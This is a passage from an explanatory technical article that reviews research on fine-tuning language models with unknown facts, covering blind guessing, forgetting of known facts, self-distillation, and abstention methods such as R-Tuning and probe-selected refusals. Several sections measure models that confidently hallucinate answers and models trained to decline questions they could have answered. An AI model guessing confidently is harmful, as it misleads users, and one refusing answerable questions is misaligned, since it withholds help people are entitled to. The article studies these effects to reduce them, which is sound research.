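Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy. Most of the advantage over fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy with early stopping was 69.9% compared with 60.1%. Training on facts the model recalls under some prompts seems to help it recall other such facts. The natural mix did about as well with early stopping, so a training set may only need to include some MaybeKnown facts.

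Training only on Unknown facts reduced overall accuracy from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% at the last epoch. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had once answered correctly under every prompt, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. These questions make up 24% of the test set, so they account for about nine of the 12 points lost overall.

These experiments used one model from 2023 and scored short answers by exact match. Their main result has since held up in newer models, but researchers still disagree about the explanation.

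### What unfamiliar examples teach

When a model can't connect a training question to anything it has stored, it can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers are common for such questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that models learn a "blind guess" in this way and fall back on it for unfamiliar questions later. The blind guess is the single distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples:

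P_blind = argmin_P Σᵢ loss(P, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the target answer for unfamiliar example i, and P doesn't depend on the question. Suppose the correct option is B for half the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions and C for the other half. A model that gives all four options equal probability has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Putting 50% on B and 50% on C reduces the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the model hasn't learned any of the facts.

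Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They estimated how unfamiliar each question was from the probability the pretrained model gave to the right answer. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both fine-tuned models did well on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over all four options, while those of the model trained on the second approached an even split between B and C.

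In a similar experiment on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. The model then declined more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model declined equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To teach a model when to abstain, the refusals therefore have to be attached to questions it can't answer, and finding those questions requires labels or a map.

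Gekhman and colleagues got a compatible result when they replaced the answers to all the Unknown examples in their half-Unknown set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% without the replacement. After 50 epochs, it answered slightly fewer questions, but its accuracy on those was still 61.8%. Relabelling prevented most of the damage from long training, but it also reduced the number of correct answers with early stopping.

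The blind guess also depends on the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When abstaining also scored −3, models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, but when it scored 0, they increasingly abstained. When abstaining scores 0, answering scores better on average only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

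Reward models, which predict these scores when checking every answer would be too expensive, have the same weakness. If the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data are mostly true, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training one on answers sampled from Llama 2 itself, which were mostly false when the subject was unfamiliar. In biographies, 64% of facts were true after reinforcement learning with this reward model, compared with 53% with one trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% after ordinary fine-tuning alone.

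### Forgetting facts the model knew

Blind guessing explains what a model does with questions it can't answer, but not why Gekhman and colleagues' models also failed on questions they could answer before. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues treat this failure as forgetting, a familiar problem when a neural network learns one thing after another, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They repeated the experiment mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations, then tested the model on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data.

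Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off afterwards. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%. Standard fine-tuning also led to forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts.

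Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less well. In the 1.5B model, it dropped from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts that were not in the training data. A map of the model's knowledge could easily mistake these facts for safe ones, because a model may get them right in most tests before fine-tuning and then lose many of them.

Training only on HighlyKnown facts also had a drawback, because it lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 15% to 5%, whereas training with Unknown facts left it at about 14%. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that HighlyKnown facts alone are a poor training set, although the two experiments used different models and relations.

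### Training only part of the model

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained only one of these parts and froze the other weights to test whether a model could learn the question format without learning new facts. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

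| Weights trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no Unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned almost none of the new facts and retained most of the old ones. It still learned the question format, though it did slightly worse on the known training facts. Across these settings, held-out accuracy fell as the model learned more Unknown facts, which suggests that how many new facts the model learns matters more than which weights change.

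The same method failed in the two larger models because training all their attention weights still let them learn enough new facts to cause forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues had to train just one of the attention matrices and freeze everything else to protect the old facts. Developers using this method should therefore test which weights are safe to train in their particular model.

### Self-distillation

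Freezing weights is no use if the model needs to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the question format. They saved a copy as a fixed "teacher" and continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

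L = L_task + λτ² · KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

L_task is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The distributions p and q are the teacher's and the current model's probabilities for that token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the teacher gives Italy 0.9 and Greece 0.1, and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. Training averages the penalty over the tokens in each batch.

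Kaplan and colleagues set λ, the weight on the penalty, to 1. They set the temperature τ to 0.5, which sharpens both distributions before the comparison, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01. The two parts of the loss conflict on new facts because the teacher doesn't predict the new answers. With a larger λ, the model learned new facts more slowly, and with a smaller one, it forgot more.

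With self-distillation, held-out accuracy fell only about two points from its peak, to 90.8%, and the model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts. The worst teacher was a copy of the model from before any fine-tuning, probably because it had not learned the question format and held the new model back from learning it.

Methods that restrict changes to the weights were much less effective. Kaplan and colleagues tried four: weight decay, a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy's weights, a version of that penalty that protects the weights most important for known facts, and LoRA. At their best settings, these methods reached held-out accuracies of 80% to 83%, compared with 78% for standard fine-tuning. Stronger penalties could protect more old facts, but only by stopping the model from learning many of the new ones.

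### Results on Alpaca

Ordinary instruction data rarely consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. They kept the same settings for self-distillation. To measure forgetting, they wrote questions about facts in Alpaca, held some of them out, and tested the model on the 229 that SliCK labelled HighlyKnown. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the fine-tuned model's responses with reference responses.

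| Training | Preferred on AlpacaEval | Final factual accuracy | Change from the best accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Self-distillation and attention-only training both ended with higher factual accuracy than standard fine-tuning. The 7.4-point loss from standard fine-tuning overstates the damage, because it is measured from the run's peak of 86.9% after three epochs. Compared with the model before training, the loss is only 2.6 points, or about six questions. Standard fine-tuning ended up answering 13 fewer questions correctly than self-distillation.

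Stopping the standard run after three epochs would therefore have given better factual accuracy than either remedy. But a developer might not stop there. Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth epoch by its AlpacaEval score, and factual accuracy had already fallen to 80.3% by then. This supports the concern that one stopping point may not suit every goal, so a developer using early stopping should monitor accuracy on known facts separately from the main task.

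On AlpacaEval, all three methods did clearly better than the untrained model at following instructions, but the differences between them could be noise. The results come from only 200 instructions, so each rate has a margin of error of about seven points.

### Capacity, interference and imitation

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the forgetting. The model may have limited capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. New facts may interfere with old ones that have similar hidden states. Or the model may learn to answer even when it doesn't know, because it imitates training examples that always give an answer.

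To separate these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both conditions.

Fine-tuning on a million new facts about the name-like places reduced accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points. The identifiers reduced it by no more than four points at any scale from a thousand facts to a million. Changing the answers made little difference. Whether Kaplan and colleagues used real countries, invented countries or random labels as answers, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about four with identifiers.

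Limited capacity can't explain this, because a million facts about identifiers should take up about as much room as a million facts about names. Capacity could still matter for a much larger set of new facts, though. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than eight bits, so a million such facts contain under a megabyte of information, which is very little for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

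Interference fits the results better. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar each kind was to real city names in the original model's last layer, then trained on 10,000 facts about each kind.

| Invented subjects | Cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
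|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Changes in the hidden states of held-out places also fit this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues measured the change as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a name's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The change reached about 5% in every condition during the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. It then rose to 11% with name-like places but stayed near 5% with identifiers. With self-distillation, it stayed near 5% even for name-like places.

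They offer a simple mathematical account of how learning one fact can damage another. It treats the model as a memory that links a subject's hidden state k to a vector u for the answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η · [u_y · (u_new − ū)] · [k_new · k_old]

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score as the answer for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the hidden states of Bergadena and Milan. If Greece's score overtakes Italy's, the model has forgotten where Milan is.

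Over many new facts, these changes accumulate. In the model, the chance of forgetting rises with

η√(S/d) / m, where S = Σ(k_new · k_old)²

The sum runs over the new facts, d is the number of entries in a hidden state, and m is the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor before fine-tuning. A small lead makes a fact easier to lose, which is consistent with models forgetting more of the MaybeKnown facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

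The formula should not be taken literally. With an average similarity of at least 0.45, a million identifiers would have a total S of over 200,000 for a typical real city, while the total for ten thousand name-like places can't exceed 10,000, because cosine similarity is never above 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about four points and the names caused a drop of ten. Perhaps all hidden states share some features that raise their similarity without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and their experiments are better evidence for interference than the formula is.

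Kaplan and colleagues regard the results as evidence against imitation, since the model practised answering equally often with names and identifiers. This rules out a general habit of answering as the main cause of forgetting. It doesn't rule out a narrower habit, because a model might learn to give arbitrary countries only for subjects that look like the invented ones. They also measured accuracy only on facts the model knew, so imitation could still explain why a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions when it should abstain.

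An experiment with longer answers in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points that way. The researchers split the responses in an instruction dataset into individual claims and checked which ones Qwen3-4B could consistently recall. They made three training sets in which the model knew all, half or none of the remaining factual claims. Each set had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and 302 with refusals. After fine-tuning, they asked for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

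| Known claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 | 39.1% |

All the models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims often declined to answer. Kang and colleagues' blind guess plausibly explains why. If the training answers contain only known claims, refusals are the main response in the data to prompts the model can't answer. Adding unknown claims trains it to answer such prompts too.

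The share of supported claims was almost the same whether half or none of the training claims were known. This differs from the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues found, and suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. However, this is one experiment on one model, and the training responses with only known claims also contained more claims on average (16.5, compared with 13.8 and 12.6 in the other two conditions). On WildHalu, which asks about a wider range of subjects, the share supported was 84.7% with only known claims and about 79% in the other two conditions.

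## Choosing which facts to reinforce, leave out or mark as unknown

Most fine-tuning examples contain facts, even if the developer only wants to teach a task or a style. A developer with a knowledge map can treat each fact in one of four ways, depending on how reliably the model recalls it and whether the developer wants the model to learn it.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
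| Keep the fact | The model recalls it at least sometimes, or the developer wants to teach it | If the fact is new, learning it can damage recall of similar facts |
| Drop it | The model doesn't know it and the task doesn't need it | The model gets no practice at handling such questions |
| Strengthen it first | The model recalls it unreliably and users will need it | Extra training takes time and money |
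| Replace the answer with an abstention | The model doesn't know it, users will ask similar questions, and errors are costly | The model starts declining questions it could answer |

The last choice needs a threshold. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c and an abstention is worth 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 when

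p > c / (1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If an error does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. A model that gets a fact right 60% of the time should therefore state it in a quiz but not in a medical tool, where the developer should reinforce the fact or teach the model to abstain. SliCK's categories are too coarse for this decision, because MaybeKnown covers facts with anywhere from one to nine correct greedy answers out of ten.

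### Dropping true claims

Deleting true statements from training data can make a model more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on three chat models with about seven billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, using either Wikipedia text or the models' own answers.

In one study, researchers split each training text into individual claims and ran every claim through the model. A linear probe on a middle layer predicted whether the claim was supported. They dropped the claims that the probe rejected and had a language model join the rest into a new text. If the probe rejected every claim, they replaced the text with a refusal. They also kept the number of claims per example the same across conditions, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

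These are the shares of supported claims in biographies of people who were not in the training data:

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims accepted by the probe | 66.9% | 42.6% | – |
| Model's own, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own, claims accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

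The comparison between the second and third rows matters most for a knowledge map, because both used claims from Wikipedia, which were presumably true. Choosing claims that the probe accepted raised the share of supported claims by 6 to 30 points in all eight available comparisons across the three kinds of text. (The ninth is missing because the probe rejected every claim for Llama 2's biographies.) The models declined more often in some comparisons and less often in others, so extra refusals can't explain the whole gain.

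The fine-tuned models also wrote much less. With the best method, Mistral's biographies went from an average of 63 claims (roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported) to about 11 (roughly 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported). The short training examples caused most of this drop, since training on Wikipedia text shortened the answers just as much. The same automatic checker produced the probe's training labels and graded the final answers, so the probe may have partly learned which claims that checker accepts.

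### Choosing the least-known facts

In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, estimating which facts a model knew least and training it on those. They assumed that a model knows about as much about an entity as about the entity's neighbours in a knowledge graph. This is a form of homophily, the tendency of connected things to be alike.

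They turned each triplet into a sentence and asked the model whether it was true or false. An entity's score is the average over all the triplets it appears in:

K(v) = triplets involving v that the model calls true / all triplets involving v

The homophily of an entity compares its score with those of its neighbours:

H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over the neighbours u

If an entity scores 0.8 and its two neighbours score 0.9 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1 and 0.3, so H is 0.8. Sahu and colleagues calculated H for five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on five knowledge graphs, of which three cover general knowledge, one biomedicine and one politics. The values peaked around 0.8. Most averages were above 0.74, the figure for Citeseer, a citation network often used as an example of high homophily.

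Some of this similarity is built into the measure, because two neighbours always share at least one triplet. Suppose two neighbours have two triplets each, one of them shared, and the model answers every question by tossing a coin. Their average homophily would be 0.75, which is above Citeseer's. Two entities that share no triplets would average 0.625. Sahu and colleagues found that real neighbours were more alike than randomly chosen entities, but the random pairs usually had no triplet in common, so the comparison doesn't remove this built-in similarity. The problem is smaller for entities with many triplets. Entities have an average of about 8 triplets in T-Rex, one of the general graphs, and 29 in PharmKG, the biomedical one.

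A graph neural network predicts scores for untested entities. A text encoder first turns each entity's name into a vector. Each layer of the network then combines an entity's vector with those of its neighbours and applies a learned transformation, and the last layer outputs a predicted score. Training minimises the squared error on entities with known scores.

In an earlier version of the study, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), the predictions were off by 0.13 to 0.22 on average, depending on the graph. That is only a modest improvement over a network that received just an arbitrary code for each entity, which was off by 0.16 to 0.28. Such codes carry no information about untested entities, so this network could do little more than guess the average score.

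Sahu and colleagues then used the predictions to choose 4,000 triplets for fine-tuning:

1. Pick entities at random and take all their triplets until there are 800, which is 20% of the budget.
2. Ask the model about these 800 triplets and calculate the entities' scores.
3. Train the graph neural network on those scores and predict the score of every other entity.
4. Add triplets about the entities with the lowest predicted scores until the set is full.
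5. Fine-tune the model on all 4,000, then test it on another 2% of the graph's triplets, none of which involve an entity from the training set.

They compared this with random selection and with an ordinary neural network that made predictions without the graph. The results are averages for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B over the five graphs.

| Selection method | Selected facts the model did not recognise | Held-out facts recognised after training |
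|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 49.9% |
| Random | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| Network without the graph | 57.4% | 65.6% |
| Graph neural network | 61.2% | 67.7% |

The graph neural network found about 270 more unrecognised facts per 4,000 than random selection did. Filling the remaining 3,200 places perfectly would have raised the share of unrecognised facts to about 91%, so the network achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Most of the gain in held-out recognition, 5.1 of 7.2 points, came without the graph.

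Finding more unrecognised facts didn't reliably improve results on the held-out facts. For Llama on CoDEx-S, a general graph, the share of unrecognised facts was 12 points higher in the graph neural network's selection than in the random one, but held-out recognition was 3 points lower. Across the five graphs, the advantage over random selection averaged 11 points for Mistral and 3 for Llama. In the earlier version, which also tested Qwen2.5 7B, the graph-based selection beat the random one in 12 of 15 combinations of model and graph.

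### What the recognition score measures

Sahu and colleagues describe only true statements in both versions of the recognition test, so a model that had learned to answer "true" to everything would score 100%.

This is a serious problem because the held-out facts concern entities that were not in the training data, so training can't have taught the model these facts directly. Yet Llama's recognition on T-Rex rose from 63% to 86% even with random selection. Fine-tuning may have helped the model recall facts it had already stored, but a stronger tendency to answer "true" seems at least as likely an explanation.

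Such a habit could also explain why choosing the least-known facts worked better. The model had labelled most of these statements false, so training on them may increase its tendency to answer "true" more than training on statements it had already labelled true. Sahu and colleagues don't describe the format of their training examples, so it is hard to say how strong this effect would be. The explanation also doesn't fit the result for randomly selected PharmKG facts, where Mistral recognised fewer held-out facts after training than before (41% instead of 55%).

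Another oddity in Mistral's labels is that the model failed to recognise 73% of the randomly selected PharmKG facts but, before fine-tuning, only 45% of the held-out ones. Two random samples of this size from the same graph should not differ so much, which suggests that the prompts or scoring changed between measurements.

Testing the model on false statements as well would help show whether it has learned the facts or just accepts more statements. Suppose a model accepts 50% of true statements and 20% of false ones before training, and 68% and 38% afterwards. Its recognition score has risen by 18 points, but the gap between true and false statements is still 30 points, so it is no better at distinguishing them.

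Sahu and colleagues also did not test whether the fine-tuned models had become worse on older facts. Their selected sets contained about 2,450 unrecognised facts on average. Learning Unknown facts can make a model forget known ones, so the gains might have come with unmeasured losses.

### Adding or removing Unknown facts

The advice to train on the least-known facts and the advice to remove Unknown facts suit different goals. A drug company that wants a model to answer questions about its products without documents has to train on facts the model lacks. Examples about facts the model already recalls would use up the budget without teaching it anything new. The company should also protect the model's existing knowledge, for instance with self-distillation, and measure what it forgets.

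If a bank wants a model to answer customers in a certain tone, the training examples don't need to teach it new facts. Unknown facts then add risk without helping, so the bank should drop them or rewrite the examples around facts the model knows. It should keep some MaybeKnown facts, since Gekhman and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts gave lower accuracy.

Even when the goal is to teach the model facts, choosing the least-known ones isn't always the best use of a budget. Suppose users ask about one fact 1,000 times a month and the model gets it wrong 30% of the time, while they ask about a second fact 10 times a month and the model always gets it wrong. Fixing the first would prevent 300 errors a month, and fixing the second would prevent 10. A rule based only on what the model knows would pick the second. The earlier version of the homophily study adds to this bias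 by breaking ties in favour of entities with fewer links, which are usually more obscure. A developer should therefore multiply the map's error rates by an estimate of how often users will ask about each topic.

### Teaching abstention with R-Tuning

Dropping an Unknown fact leaves the model to guess when a user asks about it. Abstention training instead uses the fact as an example of when to decline. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this method, has a pretrained model answer every training question once, then marks the question as certain if the answer matches the reference and uncertain otherwise.

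They tried two ways of using these labels. The first keeps all the correct answers and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each one. This lets a developer choose later how confident the model must be, but it still trains the model on facts it hadn't already learned. The second replaces the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "The answer is unknown".

Zhang and colleagues report how often the model trained with replaced answers was willing to answer and how often it was then right. Multiplying the two shows how many correct answers it gave overall. These are the results for LLaMA-13B, in percent of all questions:

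| Test questions | Correct before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning: correct / wrong | With abstention: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 42 | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 34 | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 |
| MMLU, same subjects | 41 | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48 | 51 / 49 | 33 / 16 |

On familiar ParaRel domains, abstention training reduced both wrong and correct answers by about 28 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. In the other three tests, the model avoided about two or three errors for each correct answer it lost.

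The timing of the labels probably explains much of the loss on ParaRel. The model answered 42% of questions correctly before fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it had learned the format and the usual answers for each relation. Zhang and colleagues labelled the questions before fine-tuning, so they taught the model to decline many that it would have learned to answer correctly. Labelling with several solved examples in the prompt, as SliCK does, should reduce this problem. But on MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning barely raised accuracy and the model still lost 19 points of correct answers, so better timing would not prevent all needless refusals.

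Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling without reference answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, calculated the entropy of those answers, and marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. This worked slightly better than the original labels on ParaRel and gave mixed results on MMLU. But always marking half is a weakness, because a model that knows 90% of the facts in a training set would still learn to doubt half of them.

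### The procedure for Llama 3

Meta used a similar method on a commercial scale. Its report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopts the principle that training after pretraining should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
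4. Have Llama 3 judge the answers.
5. If they are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal and use it as the training answer.

This method is more careful than R-Tuning in two ways. It trains the model to refuse a question only if several of its answers are wrong, so one unlucky sample isn't enough. The wrong answers must also be informative, meaning that they make a definite claim, because a model that already replies vaguely or hesitantly doesn't need to be trained to refuse.

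Because the questions come from the model's training data, the method finds facts that the model has seen but can't produce reliably. These could include the hidden facts that Gekhman and colleagues found, for which refusal is a poor training target. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also warns that pretraining data is not always correct. If a passage gives a wrong date, the method could train the model to refuse a question it had answered correctly.

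A knowledge map could reduce the computation this procedure needs. A probe can score each question in one pass, and the developer can then sample answers only for questions with a high predicted error rate.

### Choosing refusals with a probe

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to choose the abstention examples. They argue that labels based on a single answer are often wrong near the boundary between known and unknown, because of lucky guesses and formatting errors. A model trained on these labels learns to answer some questions and decline others that look the same in its internal representations.

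They labelled 10,000 TriviaQA questions by whether the model answered correctly, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question. For each remaining question, they calculated how far its hidden state h lay from the probe's decision boundary:

distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. They kept the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary and paired those on the known side with their correct answers and those on the unknown side with "I don't know".

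An and colleagues measure success with a combined score that counts correct answers to questions the model could answer before training and refusals of those it couldn't. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 with this method and 75.0 with R-Tuning. It scored 73.3 when they used the probe's labels but kept the unclear questions. Training on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2. Keeping only the farthest 6% gave 68.1, probably because too few examples remained.

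A stricter version of R-Tuning did nearly as well, at 76.2. It samples ten answers per question and keeps only questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The probe's advantage is therefore mostly that it takes less computation, since it needs no sampled answers for the questions it selects.

The combined score can hide a large loss of correct answers. An and colleagues also tested the models on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and here they report the correct and wrong answers separately:

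| Abstention training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | – |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% | 0.6 |
| Probe labels, no filter | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Probe labels, clear cases only | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% | 1.0 |

Training on only the clear cases gave a slightly higher combined score than training without the filter, 61.8 compared with 61.0. But it reduced errors by only four more points while reducing correct answers by almost 16 more. Most developers would surely prefer the model trained without the filter. The tradeoff may be better for stored facts, since these questions test reading more than recall. Developers should still look at correct and wrong answers separately before choosing a method.

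The mix of examples also affects how often a model declines. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and found that a larger share of known questions led to more correct answers but also more hallucinations. Developers can easily adjust a cautious model by changing this mix, but that can't remove both hallucinations and unnecessary refusals at once.

The questions near the boundary still need attention, because users will ask them too. Many probably concern facts that the model recalls only some of the time. Those that matter to users are good candidates to reinforce before fine-tuning.

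### Needless refusals

A refusal is needless if the model could have given the right answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) and An and colleagues both count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before abstention training. This requires keeping the original model's answers, and the labels are only as reliable as those answers. If the original model was right by a lucky guess, a sensible refusal later is counted as needless.

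A model's refusal rate alone isn't enough to decide which facts to reinforce, leave out or mark as unknown. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. Some of those refusals may have been needless, but the rates don't show how many.

Tests with unanswerable questions have the opposite weakness, because a model that declined every question would score 100%. After abstention training with replaced answers, Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA-13B declined at least 99% of questions about false premises and invented concepts. Developers should always report such a score next to the refusal rate on questions the model used to answer correctly.

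### Updating the labels during training

Abstention labels describe a model at the time they are made, but training then changes the model. *KARL* (2026) criticises supervised methods because their labels are fixed and specific to one model, and because the model may memorise patterns of refusal without learning to judge what it knows. With reinforcement learning, developers can recalculate the labels during training.

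*REIN* (2026) tests whether the current model knows a fact by sampling several of its answers to each question. If at least one is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and the reward penalises abstaining. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't teach the model to abstain when it can sometimes recall the fact.

This rule is generous, because if a model gets a fact right 10% of the time, eight samples will include a correct answer in 57% of cases (1 − 0.9⁸). Training would then discourage the model from abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong. The same training also rewards the correct answer and may make it more frequent, but if it doesn't, the model will hallucinate more on these questions. A developer could instead require the share of correct samples to exceed c/(1 + c), to account for how serious errors are.

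### Protecting similar entities

A developer who teaches a model new facts must also choose which old ones to protect. Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching new facts does the most damage to known facts about entities with similar hidden states. This implies that a developer adding facts about small Italian towns should give more priority to protecting facts about Italian cities than facts about chemical elements.

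In the standard fine-tuning runs, the model kept nearly all the known facts it trained on but forgot many others from the same relations. The choice of known facts for the training set therefore seems to matter.

A map could help the developer choose which facts to reinforce. The developer would compare the hidden states of the new names with those of entities the model knows and list the closest matches. Among the facts about these entities, the MaybeKnown ones are at the greatest risk of being forgotten. The developer could add questions about half of the list to the training set and use the other half to test for forgetting.

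Links in a knowledge graph would be a poor guide to which names are similar inside the model. A graph links Milan to Italy, but the names most similar to Milan in the model are probably other cities, which may have no link to Milan in the graph.

This advice is inferred from the interference results. Kaplan and colleagues drew their known training facts from the same relations without selecting for similarity, so their main experiments don't show how much selecting for similarity would help. A direct test would add the same number of known facts to two training sets, chosen by similarity in one and at random in the other, and compare how much each model forgets.

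## Strengthening weak facts before and during fine-tuning

Once a developer has used a map to identify weak facts that users will need, they have to find training text that makes the model recall those facts reliably. Adding another copy of the sentence that states a fact may not be enough, because a model can learn to recite a sentence without being able to answer questions about it. For example, it might correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fail when a user asks which city Lincoln was born in.

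### Varied phrasing

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this problem with 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what their models had read. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence was worded using one of about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had therefore read about the people in the test but had not been trained on questions about them.

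| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with a random sentence order for each person | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording in five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings in random orders | 96.6% |

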